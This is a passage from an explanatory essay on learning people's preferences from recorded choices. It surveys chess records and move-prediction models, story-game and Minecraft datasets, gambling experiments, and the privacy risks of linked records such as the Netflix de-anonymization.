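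Repeated choices by the same person show whether an even split comes from opposing groups or from people who waver. Two customers picked at random from the canteen choose differently 50% of the time, but a customer who orders twice changes her choice only $2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12$, or 21%, of the time. Both figures would be 50% if everyone wavered or if no one had a preference, but a "don't mind" box on the form would identify customers with no preference. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person's two answers are independent given her tastes, so someone who remembers her last order and repeats it will look more decided than she is.

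Averaging also hides how strongly people feel. If 60 customers prefer chilli by 2 and 40 dislike it by 10, about 53% of orders are for chilli, which looks like a slight preference for it. Yet the average difference in value is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 10 = -2.8$, which is strongly against chilli. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that when people differ, nobody can recover their average reward from anonymous choices. A persistent identifier for each person lets the researcher estimate individual weights before combining them. She still faces the problem of comparing strength of feeling between people, as with Alice and Ben.

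### Who made the choices?

Some of the choices in a dataset may have been made by programs. Carlson checked accounts on Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its games. Among players rated 3000 or more, chess programs and accounts that the site had flagged for breaking its rules supplied 76 to 98% of the raw data. A researcher who used these games without checking the accounts would mostly be learning from choices made by software. At club level, such accounts supplied hardly any of the data.

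Even when the players are human, they may not represent the people a machine will serve. *Data for IRL* gives the example of a machine that learns only from a Silicon Valley programmer or only from an Indian farmer, and would serve the other badly. Recording players' age, country and occupation lets researchers see who is missing, but also makes each player easier to identify.

### Identifiers and privacy

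The long, linked records that make individual estimates precise are also the easiest to trace back to a person. In 2006, the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Netflix had replaced the subscribers' names with numbers, but *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that this gave them little protection.

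Their method starts with a few films that someone is known to have rated and the approximate dates. It scores every record by how well it matches, giving more weight to films that few people rated, and accepts the best match only if it scores well above the runner-up. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, the method could uniquely identify 99% of records. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough, and someone could learn that much by chatting with a colleague about films.

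Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the dataset with public ratings by a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, and found two very strong matches. They had no independent confirmation of the matches, and the sample was too small to show how many people were at risk. But one of the matched records included ratings of political, religious and gay-themed films that the user had not made public on IMDb.

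Netflix announced a second contest in 2009, with added demographic data. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, raised concerns. A lawsuit followed, alleging that Netflix had broken a federal law against sharing customers' film preferences (AP, *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest*, 2010). Netflix cancelled the contest and, according to a letter from the agency (Mithal, 2010), promised to release any later data only to researchers who agreed by contract to limits on its use.

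Chess moves can identify people, as film choices can. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a neural network to describe a player's style as a list of numbers, based on their games. Given 100 games by an unknown player and 100 by each of 2,844 candidates, it picked the right candidate 98% of the time. Much of that accuracy came from memorized openings, but the network was still right 86% of the time when given only the moves from move 15 onwards. Among 41,184 candidates, the figure was 54%. Giving a player a new ID number for each batch of games would therefore not reliably prevent someone from linking the batches.

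Written explanations increase the risk that people will be identified, but they are also a good source of independent reports about what people wanted. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their real identities, then asked an AI agent to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, for one to four dollars per profile. These users were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. But the agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that a company had partly redacted before publication.

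McIlroy-Young and colleagues justify using the chess games by saying they are public and not sensitive, but acknowledge that people may expect to stay anonymous without knowing how revealing their data is. Someone who lets a website publish her games has not obviously agreed to let a researcher link her accounts or infer what she values. A researcher who collects new data can ask people for permission to link their choices over time and share them under contract, but often has no way to ask the people whose choices appear in old public records.

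## What do chess and other games with a fixed goal show?

Chess records meet more of these requirements than most datasets do. The rules fix the choice set, both players see the whole board, and a username links each person's games. The result also has a small real consequence, because it changes the players' public ratings, which estimate their strength.

By the end of June 2026, Lichess had published 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess. The compressed files take up 2.51 terabytes and unpack to about seven times that size. For each game, they give the players' usernames and ratings, the date, the opening, every move, the result and the time limit. For games since April 2017, they also give the time left on the clock after each move, to the second. About 6% of the games include evaluations by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Lichess' *standard-chess-games*, a copy of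 the records on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, has a CC0 licence, which lets anyone use them for any purpose.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains that a player has a separate rating for each speed of play, from 30 seconds per player for the whole game to more than 15 minutes. A rating of 1500 in the fastest games therefore doesn't describe the same ability as 1500 in the slowest. Lichess also lists faults in its data. A fire at a data centre left some games from March 2021 with the wrong result, and in some periods a few people played rated games against themselves. The files label programs that play through the site's official interface, but not people who secretly copy a program's moves.

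### An engine as a yardstick

A chess program, or engine, estimates how good each move is. Engines now play far better than any human, so the gap between the engine's estimates for its best move and the player's move is a good first measure of the player's error.

Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, measured this gap in 726,120 positions from tournaments played between 2010 and 2012, using four engines. An engine gives its values in hundredths of a pawn, which is an awkward unit for a reward because players want to win games and have no use for pawns as such. Regan and colleagues therefore worked out how many points players went on to score from positions of each value, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. A simple curve that fits their data well is

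$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.0076\,v}},$$

where $v$ is Stockfish's value for the position. In an even game, a mistake that costs one pawn lowers the expected score from 0.50 to 0.32. For a player who is already five pawns ahead, the same mistake lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.95.

Measured in engine units, people's errors were larger in more one-sided games, and this effect was much weaker in games between computers. One explanation is a perceptual bias in which people judge a difference by its proportion to the whole, so a pawn looks small to someone who is five pawns ahead, just as a dollar off looks smaller on a car than on a sandwich. The other explanation is that players sensibly take more risks when a mistake does less harm, in which case many of the measured errors are not real mistakes.

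Regan and colleagues partly separated the perceptual explanation from the risk-management one. When two players' ratings differ by 150 points, the position that gives them equal chances shifts by about a pawn on Stockfish's scale. If players were managing risk, the position where they make the smallest errors should shift too, but it stayed where the engine rated the game as even. This favours the perceptual explanation but doesn't settle the question.

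They also found that, in positions with the same engine value, people scored 2 to 3% less when it was their own turn than when it was their opponent's, probably because the player to move has the first chance to blunder. Computers showed no such gap. An engine's value describes how the game would go between players who rarely blunder, so a move that sets a trap can be a good choice against a human and still count as an error on the engine's scale.

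### From moves to consistency

Suppose a player is choosing among three moves, A, B and C, with winning chances of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30, counting a draw as half a win. These chances can serve as the rewards in the softmax rule. With a consistency parameter $\beta$ of 10, the three exponentials are $e^{6} \approx 403$, $e^{5.5} \approx 245$ and $e^{3} \approx 20$, so she plays A about 60% of the time, B 37% and C 3%. With $\beta = 3$, she plays them about 44%, 38% and 18% of the time.

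A researcher who sees only the choices can run this calculation backwards, using

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(C)} = \beta\,(0.60 - 0.30).$$

If the player chooses A 20 times as often as C, the left-hand side is about 3, so $\beta$ is 10. We can calculate $\beta$ from the choices in chess because the engine supplies the difference in value. We had no such measure for Alice's lunches, so we could not separate her consistency from the strength of her preference.

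The player with $\beta = 10$ gives up about 0.03 of a win on an average move of this kind, and the player with $\beta = 3$ gives up about 0.07. Whether $\beta$ can be read as skill depends on what the player wants from the game. For example, a player in the last round of a tournament might need only a draw to win first prize, and so value a draw as much as a win.

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw counts half | Value if a draw is as good as a win |
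|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| C | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With $\beta = 10$, the player now plays B 91% of the time and A and C 4.5% each. A researcher who still counts a draw as half a win would find that $\beta \approx 4.3$ fits these choices best, and would conclude that the player is less than half as consistent as she really is, although only her goal has changed.

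The fit is poor enough for the researcher to notice a problem, because $\beta = 4.3$ implies that the player chooses A 48% of the time. She could then treat the value of a draw, $d$, as a second unknown. The player chooses A and C equally often, so their values must be equal, which means $0.60 = 0.60d$ and $d = 1$. The player chooses B 20 times as often as A, which gives $\beta = 10$ again.

Chess choices can reveal a small preference, such as how much someone wants a draw, if the researcher trusts the softmax rule and the engine's estimates of wins and draws. No one faces the same middlegame position a hundred times, so the researcher has to combine many positions and assume that $\beta$ and $d$ stay the same across them. That assumption fails if only some of the games were played in a last round. Other motives, such as practising a new opening or finishing early, cause the same problem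 and are harder to express as a single number.

### Predicting the human move

Many researchers skip the choice rule and train a neural network to predict what people will play. The network models the players' policy but doesn't separate what they want from the mistakes they make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* introduced the best-known series of these networks, Maia, in 2020. Each network was trained on Lichess games by players in one rating range to predict the human's move instead of the best move.

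The usual score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top prediction is the move the human played. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares the main systems on the same 884,049 positions.

| System | Year | Accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 2020 | 51.6% | Separate networks for different ratings |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% | One network for all ratings |
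| Allie | 2024 | 55.9% | Uses the whole game so far and searches ahead |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% | Uses the last eight positions, with a network built around the squares of the board |

An accuracy of 57% has to be judged against the highest accuracy possible. The player in the example with $\beta = 10$ chooses her favourite move 60% of the time, so even a model that knew her exact probabilities would match only 60% of her moves. At $\beta = 3$ it would match 44%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that prediction has reached a ceiling of about 50% for weak and average players, because their play is inconsistent. Very strong players are harder to model but more consistent, and for them Maia-3 improved on the best system without search by up to 5 points.

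In one experiment, a small version of Maia-3 matched 54.0% of players' moves when given only the current position, and 55.4% when also given the previous seven. Going back 31 positions brought no further gain. The improvement was largest for weaker players. The current position contains nearly everything that matters for finding the best move, so the extra accuracy probably comes from clues about the player, such as the plan she is following or the mistakes she tends to make. Standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that a person's choice depends only on her present situation, which is slightly wrong in chess.

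### What the filters take out

The 884,049 test positions come from blitz games, in which each player has between three and eight minutes. The Allie team removed the first 10 moves of each game, because players and models can memorize them. They also removed everything after a player first had less than 30 seconds left, because hurried moves are noisier. Monroe and colleagues kept the openings when training Maia-3 but dropped the hurried moves.

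Both filters make sense for comparing predictors, but they change the sample. They remove games that end within ten moves, and they leave fewer endgames, which come when clocks are running low, and fewer moves by people who habitually run short of time. They also remove many of the worst blunders, so a planner fitted to the remaining moves will probably look more consistent than the same people are over whole games. The opening filter also removes the choice of opening, one of the few choices in chess that depend largely on taste, because several openings give almost equal chances.

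Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, instead studied only openings, in games with 10 to 20 minutes per player. They turned textbook advice, such as controlling the centre and castling early, into a small set of features, and report that these predicted intermediate players' moves better than Maia did. They balanced the numbers of played and unplayed moves in their data, so their figures are hard to compare with those in the table. But people can read the features, which helps researchers who want to know why players choose as they do.

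### Modelling one player

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Maia4All, which can model a new player from about 20 games. The method first retrains Maia-2 on "prototype" players with many games, giving each a list of numbers that adjusts the network's predictions. For a new player, a second network finds a similar prototype and copies its numbers. The method then adjusts only the copied numbers, using the new player's games. Accuracy at predicting new players' moves rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, about the same gain as an earlier method achieved with 5,000 games per player, or about 1,000 hours of play.

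The 20 games are enough only because other people have supplied many more. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) note in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* that each prototype needs about 2,500 games. They used a simpler method, without prototypes, to adapt Maia-2 to 16 leading twentieth-century players, such as Fischer and Kasparov. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%.

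Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that move-matching is a poor measure of style, because a player might reasonably have chosen another move in the same position. They compared the overall distribution of each player's moves with the model's, on a scale where 0 means identical. When they made the model of Fischer look ahead before moving, its move-matching accuracy fell to 26.3%, but the distance between its distribution and Fischer's also fell, from 0.141 to 0.101. They admit that looking ahead may simply have smoothed the distribution, so the improvement doesn't show that the model captured Fischer's style. Still, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models of the same person.

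### What thinking time adds

Clock times give a second measurement of each decision. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, a system trained to predict a player's move, how long they would think, and when they would resign. Its predicted thinking times correlated strongly with the real ones, but it tended to underestimate long thinks, probably because players make most blitz moves in under five seconds.

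In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2022) used a chess engine to estimate, for millions of moves in online games, how much a player could gain by looking further ahead instead of choosing on a first impression. Players thought longer in positions where the gain was larger, and this difference was greater for stronger players. This suggests that players make some errors because they are saving time for later moves. A model of their planning that leaves out the clock would treat those errors as noise.

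*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) found that faster moves in professional chess were better on average. Players think longest about difficult positions, where they also make more mistakes. This complicates the use of response times to measure preferences. A slow choice may mean that two options are nearly equal in value, or that one is much better and the player has trouble seeing which.

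### Smaller puzzles and larger maps

Chess is too complicated for a researcher to write down most of what a player considers. In *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a simpler game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They collected games in the laboratory and from more than a million users of a mobile app. Their model scores each position using simple patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and explores the most promising continuations. It sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. They fitted the model to people's moves and found that better players planned further ahead. They also checked it against response times and eye movements, which makes it a more credible account of how people plan than a match with moves alone would.

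In Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game that tests navigation, players study a map with marked checkpoints, then steer a boat to them from memory. In *Entropy of City Street Networks Linked to Future Spatial Navigation Ability* (2022), Coutrot, Manley and colleagues analysed the play of 397,162 people in 38 countries. People who had grown up outside cities navigated better on average. People who had grown up in cities with a street grid, such as Chicago, did relatively well on levels with a regular layout and worse on irregular ones. A researcher who assumed that everyone plans routes the same way could mistake a detour that reflects someone's upbringing for a preference for the longer route.

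In Wikispeedia, players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another by clicking links. *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (West and Leskovec, 2012) studied more than 30,000 of these paths. Most players went first to a general article with many links, then moved towards the target through related articles. Their paths were efficient but differed from the shortest ones in consistent ways. West and Leskovec also trained a model to predict the target from a player's first few clicks. This is a small test of goal inference on real people, since the researchers know each target and can hide it from the model.

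Go and StarCraft also have large public records. For Go, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that predicted 57.0% of strong players' moves, and engines now supply good values for each move. But *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, found that their decisions improved after AI programs began to beat the best humans. A planner fitted to older games would therefore underrate today's players. StarCraft is a war game in which both sides act continuously and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) used 971,000 recorded games,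 which is enough to train a good imitator, but a researcher would have to work out what each player knew at every moment before calling an action a mistake.

### Hiding the goal

Chess variants allow an especially clean test of whether an inference method can find a hidden goal. Lichess' *Rated Games Dataset* includes about 7.5 million games of King of the Hill, in which a player can also win by moving her king to one of the four central squares. The legal moves are the same as in ordinary chess until someone wins. A researcher could have the method learn the planner from standard games with the goal given, then test whether it can infer from King of the Hill games, without being given the goal, that reaching the centre is valuable. Shah and colleagues tried this kind of transfer with simulated agents, whereas this test would use games with human errors.

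Antichess, a variant in which a player wins by losing all her pieces or having no legal move, is a harder test. Lichess has published 36.6 million rated antichess games. Losing a queen is usually a blunder in standard chess but can be progress in antichess, so a method with the fixed assumption that people want to keep their pieces would rate antichess players as terrible at chess. Players also have to capture when they can, so the researcher must leave all other moves out of the choice set when a capture is available. Otherwise, forced captures will look like a preference for capturing.

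Success on these tests would show that a method can recover a goal that can be stated in one sentence from the choices of people openly pursuing it. Most of what people want is harder to state, and they may not pursue it consistently. A planner learned from chess may also not fit people's other choices, as Shah and colleagues warned.

A few choices in chess records involve life outside the game. A player who resigns a lost position gives up a small chance of a draw and gains some free time. But she may also resign because she is embarrassed, thinks it rude to play on, or wrongly believes she has no chance left, and the record of her moves is the same in each case.

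## What do story games and building games show?

Nearly everyone who plays chess wants to win, so chess records reveal little about how people differ in what they value. The games of taste that Charlie Steiner suggested to Armstrong, such as furnishing a house, may reveal more. Nobody earns points for choosing one wallpaper over another, so the choice is more likely to show what the player likes.

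The drawback is a much larger choice set. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studied house building in a simplified version of Minecraft, where players place and break blocks. In a space only 11 blocks by 10 by 10, a player has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are impossible at any given moment, and could aim to build any of over $10^{400}$ possible houses. Applying the softmax rule requires the whole choice set, and nobody can list $10^{400}$ houses, let alone work out which ones a builder considered.

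Steiner also mentioned role-playing games, which can reflect people's values even when they offer few actions. The drawback was that a machine would need common sense to understand the text. Language models now have much of that common sense, so these games have become more useful as a source of data.

### Four ways to continue a story

In July 2026, Microsoft Research published a dataset of 44,226 decisions by 8,167 people in six story games, described in *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the stories and the options in advance. At each turning point, the player picks what happens next, usually from four options. The players were unpaid members of Xbox Insiders, a programme for testing unreleased features. For each decision, the dataset includes a persistent player ID, the option picked, the options rejected and the time taken.

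To check that players weren't choosing at random, Xu and colleagues calculated the entropy of the votes at each decision point,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of votes for option $i$. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if four options are equally popular. The average was 1.04 nats, a little below the 1.10 that three equally popular options would give.

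Shared tastes may explain only part of the gap between 1.04 and 1.39, because measured entropy comes out too low when there are few votes. If only four players reach a decision point and all choose at random, the measured entropy averages 0.92 nats. A branching story spreads its players thinly over the later decision points, so some of the gap may come from small numbers.

Predictions of new choices are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used the first 80% of each person's decisions for training and tested several methods on the remaining 8,293 decisions.

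| Method | Correct predictions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 37.7% | 36.7–38.8% |
| Most popular option | 36.4% | 35.4–37.4% |
| GPT-5 with the player's history | 34.2% | 33.2–35.3% |
| GPT-5 without it | 30.9% | 29.9–31.9% |
| Random pick | 25.4% | 24.5–26.4% |

Matrix factorization gives each player and each option a short list of numbers, learned from everyone's votes, and predicts the option whose numbers best match the player's. It beat picking the most popular option by 1.3 points, or about 111 decisions. The two intervals overlap, but the difference could still be real, because both methods were tested on the same decisions and a case-by-case comparison would be more sensitive. However, the whole advantage came from people who had played only one game (38.4% against 35.2%). For people who had played more, picking the most popular option did slightly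 better (37.8% against 36.8%). If the method were picking up stable personal tastes, a longer history should have helped. Keen players may be exploring, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but overall this is weak evidence of personal taste.

They also found that matrix factorization was right 38.9% of the time when it had the player's earlier choices from the same game, and 29.1% when it had choices from other games. They conclude that preferences depend heavily on the story. But some of the gap may arise because players start a game with no history in it, and early decisions are harder to predict for all players. Picking the most popular option was right about 31% of the time at the first two decision points and 37 to 42% of the time later.

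Xu and colleagues call GPT-5's result an "Engagement Gap" and suggest that language models fall back on what the majority wants. I don't think the numbers support this, since a model that always picked the majority's option would have scored 36.4%, and GPT-5 was worse than that at guessing what most players would do. GPT-5 also had less information, because it saw only the player's own history, while the other two methods had learned from other people's votes on these stories. A fairer test would also give GPT-5 the vote counts.

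Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5 came out in 2025, but there seem to be no published results for them on Rushes. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 added less than a point, while adding the player's history added more than three, so better information about the player might help more than a better model.

### Turning one choice into three pairs

Many methods for training a reward model need pairs of options, one preferred and one rejected, so Xu and colleagues describe how to split a choice among four options into three pairs. If a player fights when she could have hidden, run or talked, fighting is the preferred option in all three pairs, and hiding, running and talking are each the rejected option in one.

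If every decision had four options, pairing the chosen option with each rejected one would turn the 44,226 decisions into 132,678 pairs. But each set of three pairs comes from a single choice, so there are still at most 44,226 independent observations, and effectively fewer if one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The pairs also can't be used to tell how a player would rank the options she rejected, such as hiding, running and talking.

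Treating the pairs as separate choices makes a researcher too confident. Suppose she has 400 decisions, each with one option to fight and three peaceful ones, and players fight 100 times. That is the quarter she would expect if fighting made an option neither better nor worse, so the estimated weight on fighting is 0. The standard error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{400 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.115.$$

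Now she splits the decisions into 1,200 pairs. The 100 fights give 300 pairs in favour of fighting. The 300 peaceful choices give 300 pairs against it, plus 600 pairs between two peaceful options, which don't bear on the question. The estimate is still 0, since 300 pairs point each way. But a program that treats the 600 relevant pairs as independent will report a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{600 \times 0.25}} \approx 0.082.$$

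The researcher would report a margin of error of 0.16 when it should be 0.23. Her "95%" interval would contain the true weight only about 83% of the time.

Splitting decisions into pairs can also spoil a test of the model. If two pairs from a decision go into the training data and the third into the test data, the training data already show which option was chosen. The researcher should keep all the pairs from a decision together, or fit the softmax rule directly to the four options. Either way, she should account for repeated decisions by the same person in the margin of error. Xu and colleagues scored their methods on whole choices, so their accuracy figures don't have the problem with pairs.

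### What were the players choosing?

Xu and colleagues present the choices as evidence of what engages people. Players weren't paid, which supports this, because they had no financial reason to click through without reading. But a player might choose to fight because she enjoys fight scenes, thinks her character is hot-headed, believes fighting is the only way to survive, or tried talking last time and wants to see what else happens. The fields that Xu and colleagues list don't include a rating of how much she enjoyed the result, though whether she kept playing would be a rough substitute.

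These distinctions may not matter much for a machine that writes stories for her, but they matter a great deal for learning her values more generally. Her vote for the fight is a revealed preference about the story, but at most a stated preference about violence, because nobody gets hurt.

GPT-4o also limited what players could express. It was told to write physical actions, not thoughts, and to make events after the opening scene "action-heavy, tense, and cinematic." A player who would rather leave the pirates and open a bakery has to pick whichever of the four options she dislikes least. Players could suggest their own options, but the recorded decisions are picks from GPT-4o's list. The listed fields don't include the options' on-screen order, so a researcher can't check whether players favoured the top one.

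For many options, the game stores several wordings and uses a fixed formula based on the player's ID to decide which one she sees. The choice of wording is unrelated to her tastes, so a researcher could measure how much wording affects choices by comparing players who saw different wordings of the same option.

The players were all English-speaking Xbox users who had volunteered for a testing programme, and Xu and colleagues warn against generalizing to people who don't play games. There is also little data on each player. The 8,167 people made 44,226 decisions, an average of 5.4 each. The average person played 1.4 games, so they made about four decisions per game. That is too few to show whether a particular player likes fights, although 195 people played all six games and left longer records. Xu and colleagues report 5.4 as the average per playthrough, rather than per person, and infer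 that many players continued past the first chapter, which has four decisions.

### Free building in Minecraft

Minecraft is at the other extreme. Players can build almost anything, and *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) points out that the game has no single objective. But many Minecraft datasets record people doing tasks that researchers set.

| Source | People | What they had to do |
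|---|---|---|
| Guss and colleagues | Number not given (1,002 sessions) | Set tasks, such as chopping trees or finding a diamond, plus some free play |
| *CraftAssist* (2019) | About 200 | Build a house in 30 minutes |
| Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD* | 20 paid contractors and three team members | Four set tasks |
| He, Weilbach and colleagues (2025), in *PLAICraft* | 232 released, from over 18,000 recorded | Play as they liked |

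The set tasks are useful for teaching a machine to play, but they mostly show how people follow instructions. Guss and colleagues paid players in game currency according to how well they did these tasks. For free play, they paid only for time spent, so that the payment wouldn't favour any particular goal. One task in Milani and colleagues' collection leaves room for taste by asking the contractor to "build a beautiful waterfall" and choose a view of it. But a contractor earning 20 dollars an hour may build what she thinks her employer would find beautiful.

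The houses in *CraftAssist* come closest to what Steiner had in mind. Builders had unlimited free materials and were told only to build a house, and the data records the time, place and material of every block they placed or broke. *Order-Aware Generative Modeling Using the 3D-Craft Dataset* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) analysed about 2,500 of these houses. The average house had 635 blocks of 11 types. Builders placed 68% of blocks within one block of the previous one, usually because they were partway through a wall or a roof. A model could therefore predict many placements by continuing the wall or roof, without learning anything about the builder's taste.

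A builder who gives her house a flat wooden roof may like flat roofs, not know how to build a sloping one, or have run out of time. Wood planks made up 20% of all blocks, more than any other material, but the record doesn't show whether builders preferred them to the other 255 materials or hardly looked at the rest. The value of a block also depends on the blocks around it. A glass block that works as a window can look like a hole in a roof, so a researcher can't give each material a fixed value and add up the values.

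Chen and colleagues also removed some of the best evidence of taste when they cleaned the data. If a builder placed a block and then replaced it, they kept only the last action, which suited their aim of predicting how a house gets built. But someone who puts up a stone wall and then rebuilds it in brick has considered both options and rejected one, and you can almost never tell that from the finished house. Chen and colleagues also removed cave homes, which were probably among the more unusual ideas. A researcher studying preferences should start from the raw actions. Collections of finished buildings are of little use because they leave out the rejected options. *Dream Cubed* (Merino, Earle and colleagues, 2026) released over two million pieces of Minecraft landscape, but the human-built part comes from only six maps and doesn't record the building process.

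Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a machine can learn a lot from such corrections. Their assistant helps a person copy a target house that only the person can see. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the person breaks one block, and the assistant removes the rest of the extra height. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with its help. But the researchers chose the houses and told the assistant that the goal was to match the target block by block, so it had to work out which house the person was building but not why anyone would want it.

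In completely free play, even the player's task is unknown. He and colleagues told people to play as they normally would in a shared world that never resets, and released 5,525 hours of play, or about 24 hours per player, far more than Rushes has per player. A player might spend an hour digging because she wants diamonds, because her friends are digging, or because she enjoys it. The recordings include what players said to each other over a voice channel. Someone who says "let's find diamonds for the new base" has given a reason that her movements alone wouldn't reveal. The talk isn't entirely spontaneous, though, because the researchers rewarded sociable players with extra time to play alone.

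A researcher could narrow the options after the fact by ignoring single blocks and recording a few larger decisions, such as whether each house has a wooden, stone or glass front. The 200 or so *CraftAssist* builders made about 12 houses each, so she could check whether two houses by the same builder match more often than two by different builders. If they do, the builders have consistent habits. She would still need to find out whether they like the result, perhaps by showing them two fronts and asking them to pick one.

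## What do large gambling experiments show?

In a gambling experiment, the researcher writes the options herself, so she doesn't have to guess which ones people considered, as she would if she watched them build houses. In a typical example from *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), people could take 27 dollars for certain, or a gamble that paid 25 dollars with a 90% chance and 92 dollars with a 10% chance.

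A choice like this meets most of the requirements that shop records and story games fail. The data includes both options. The payoffs and probabilities are on the screen, so anyone who turns down the gamble could have seen the odds. The experimenter can draw the numbers at random, so that they are unrelated to what people want. Unlike most chess moves, the choice has no correct answer. The gamble pays 31.70 dollars on average, and it is a matter of taste whether the extra 4.70 is worth the risk of ending up 2 dollars short.

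### Is caution part of the reward or part of the planner?

The simplest theory is that people take the option with the higher expected value, $\sum_i p_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is a payoff and $p_i$ its probability. People often don't, so economists use expected utility instead:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

The utility function $u$ gives the worth of each payoff to the person. If the hundredth dollar is worth less to her than the first, she may prefer a certain amount to a gamble that pays more on average. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, changes both parts of the formula:

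$$V = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\,v(x_i).$$

Here $v$ measures gains and losses from a starting point, and losses usually count for more than equal gains. The function $\pi$ turns each probability into a weight, which for small probabilities is usually larger than the probability itself.

Utility is a reward function, but it is harder to say whether the probability weighting belongs to the reward or the planner. Someone who buys lottery tickets may act as if a one-in-a-million chance were one in a thousand. If that is an error, it belongs to her planner, and a machine managing her money should correct for it. If she enjoys hoping, it belongs to her reward, and the machine should let her keep buying tickets. We can't tell which it is from her choices, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

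Choices can at least separate $u$ from $\pi$ if the gambles are varied enough. Suppose a woman finds a 50% chance of 100 dollars as good as 25 dollars for certain. Her utility might be the square root of the payoff, since $0.5\sqrt{100} = \sqrt{25}$. Or she might value money at face value and give a probability $p$ the weight $p^2$, since $0.5^2 \times 100 = 25$. Under both explanations, a chance $p$ of winning $x$ dollars is worth $p^2x$ dollars to her, so no number of choices among gambles with a single prize would separate them.

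A coin flip between 100 and 36 dollars can distinguish square-root utility from squared probabilities. With square-root utility, it is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6 = 8$, the same as 64 dollars for certain. With squared probabilities, the formula for $V$ gives each prize a weight of 0.25 and values the coin flip at 34 dollars, which is absurd because it can't pay less than 36. Cumulative prospect theory, the usual modern version, avoids this by giving the better prize a weight of 0.25 and the worse prize the remaining 0.75, for a total of 52 dollars. An experimenter can add coin flips like this one, while a researcher using lottery-ticket sales records can only study the gambles in those records.

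### Thirteen thousand gambles

The largest public set of these choices is choices13k, which has 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues released it in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). They recruited more than 12,000 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for money. Each person faced 20 problems and chose repeatedly in each, and about 16 people saw each problem. After every choice in 16 of the 20 problems, the screen showed what both options had paid.

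Many later papers report fewer problems. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (*Science*, 2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues analysed 9,831 problems from the same collection. They left out gambles with hidden probabilities and choices made without feedback.

Participants received 75 cents plus 10% of the payoff from one randomly selected choice, so their choices had real but tiny consequences. In the $27 example, always taking the gamble would add 47 cents to the bonus on average if that problem was selected. The chance of that was 1 in 20, so choosing the better option was worth about 2 cents.

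In choices13k, a negative payoff set the participant's bonus to zero, however large the loss. A participant who understood this had no reason to prefer losing 10 dollars to losing 40. She should also have taken large risks whenever both options were likely to lose, since only gains would affect her bonus. I would therefore be wary of using the dataset to measure how much people dislike losses.

The public file gives the share of choices that went to each gamble but doesn't link a person's choices across problems. Researchers therefore can't use it to tell whether someone who avoids one risk also avoids others. When choices split evenly, they also can't tell whether half the participants are cautious and half adventurous, or whether individuals waver between the gambles. A utility function fitted to these shares describes an average participant who may not resemble any real person.

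### Which kind of theory predicts best?

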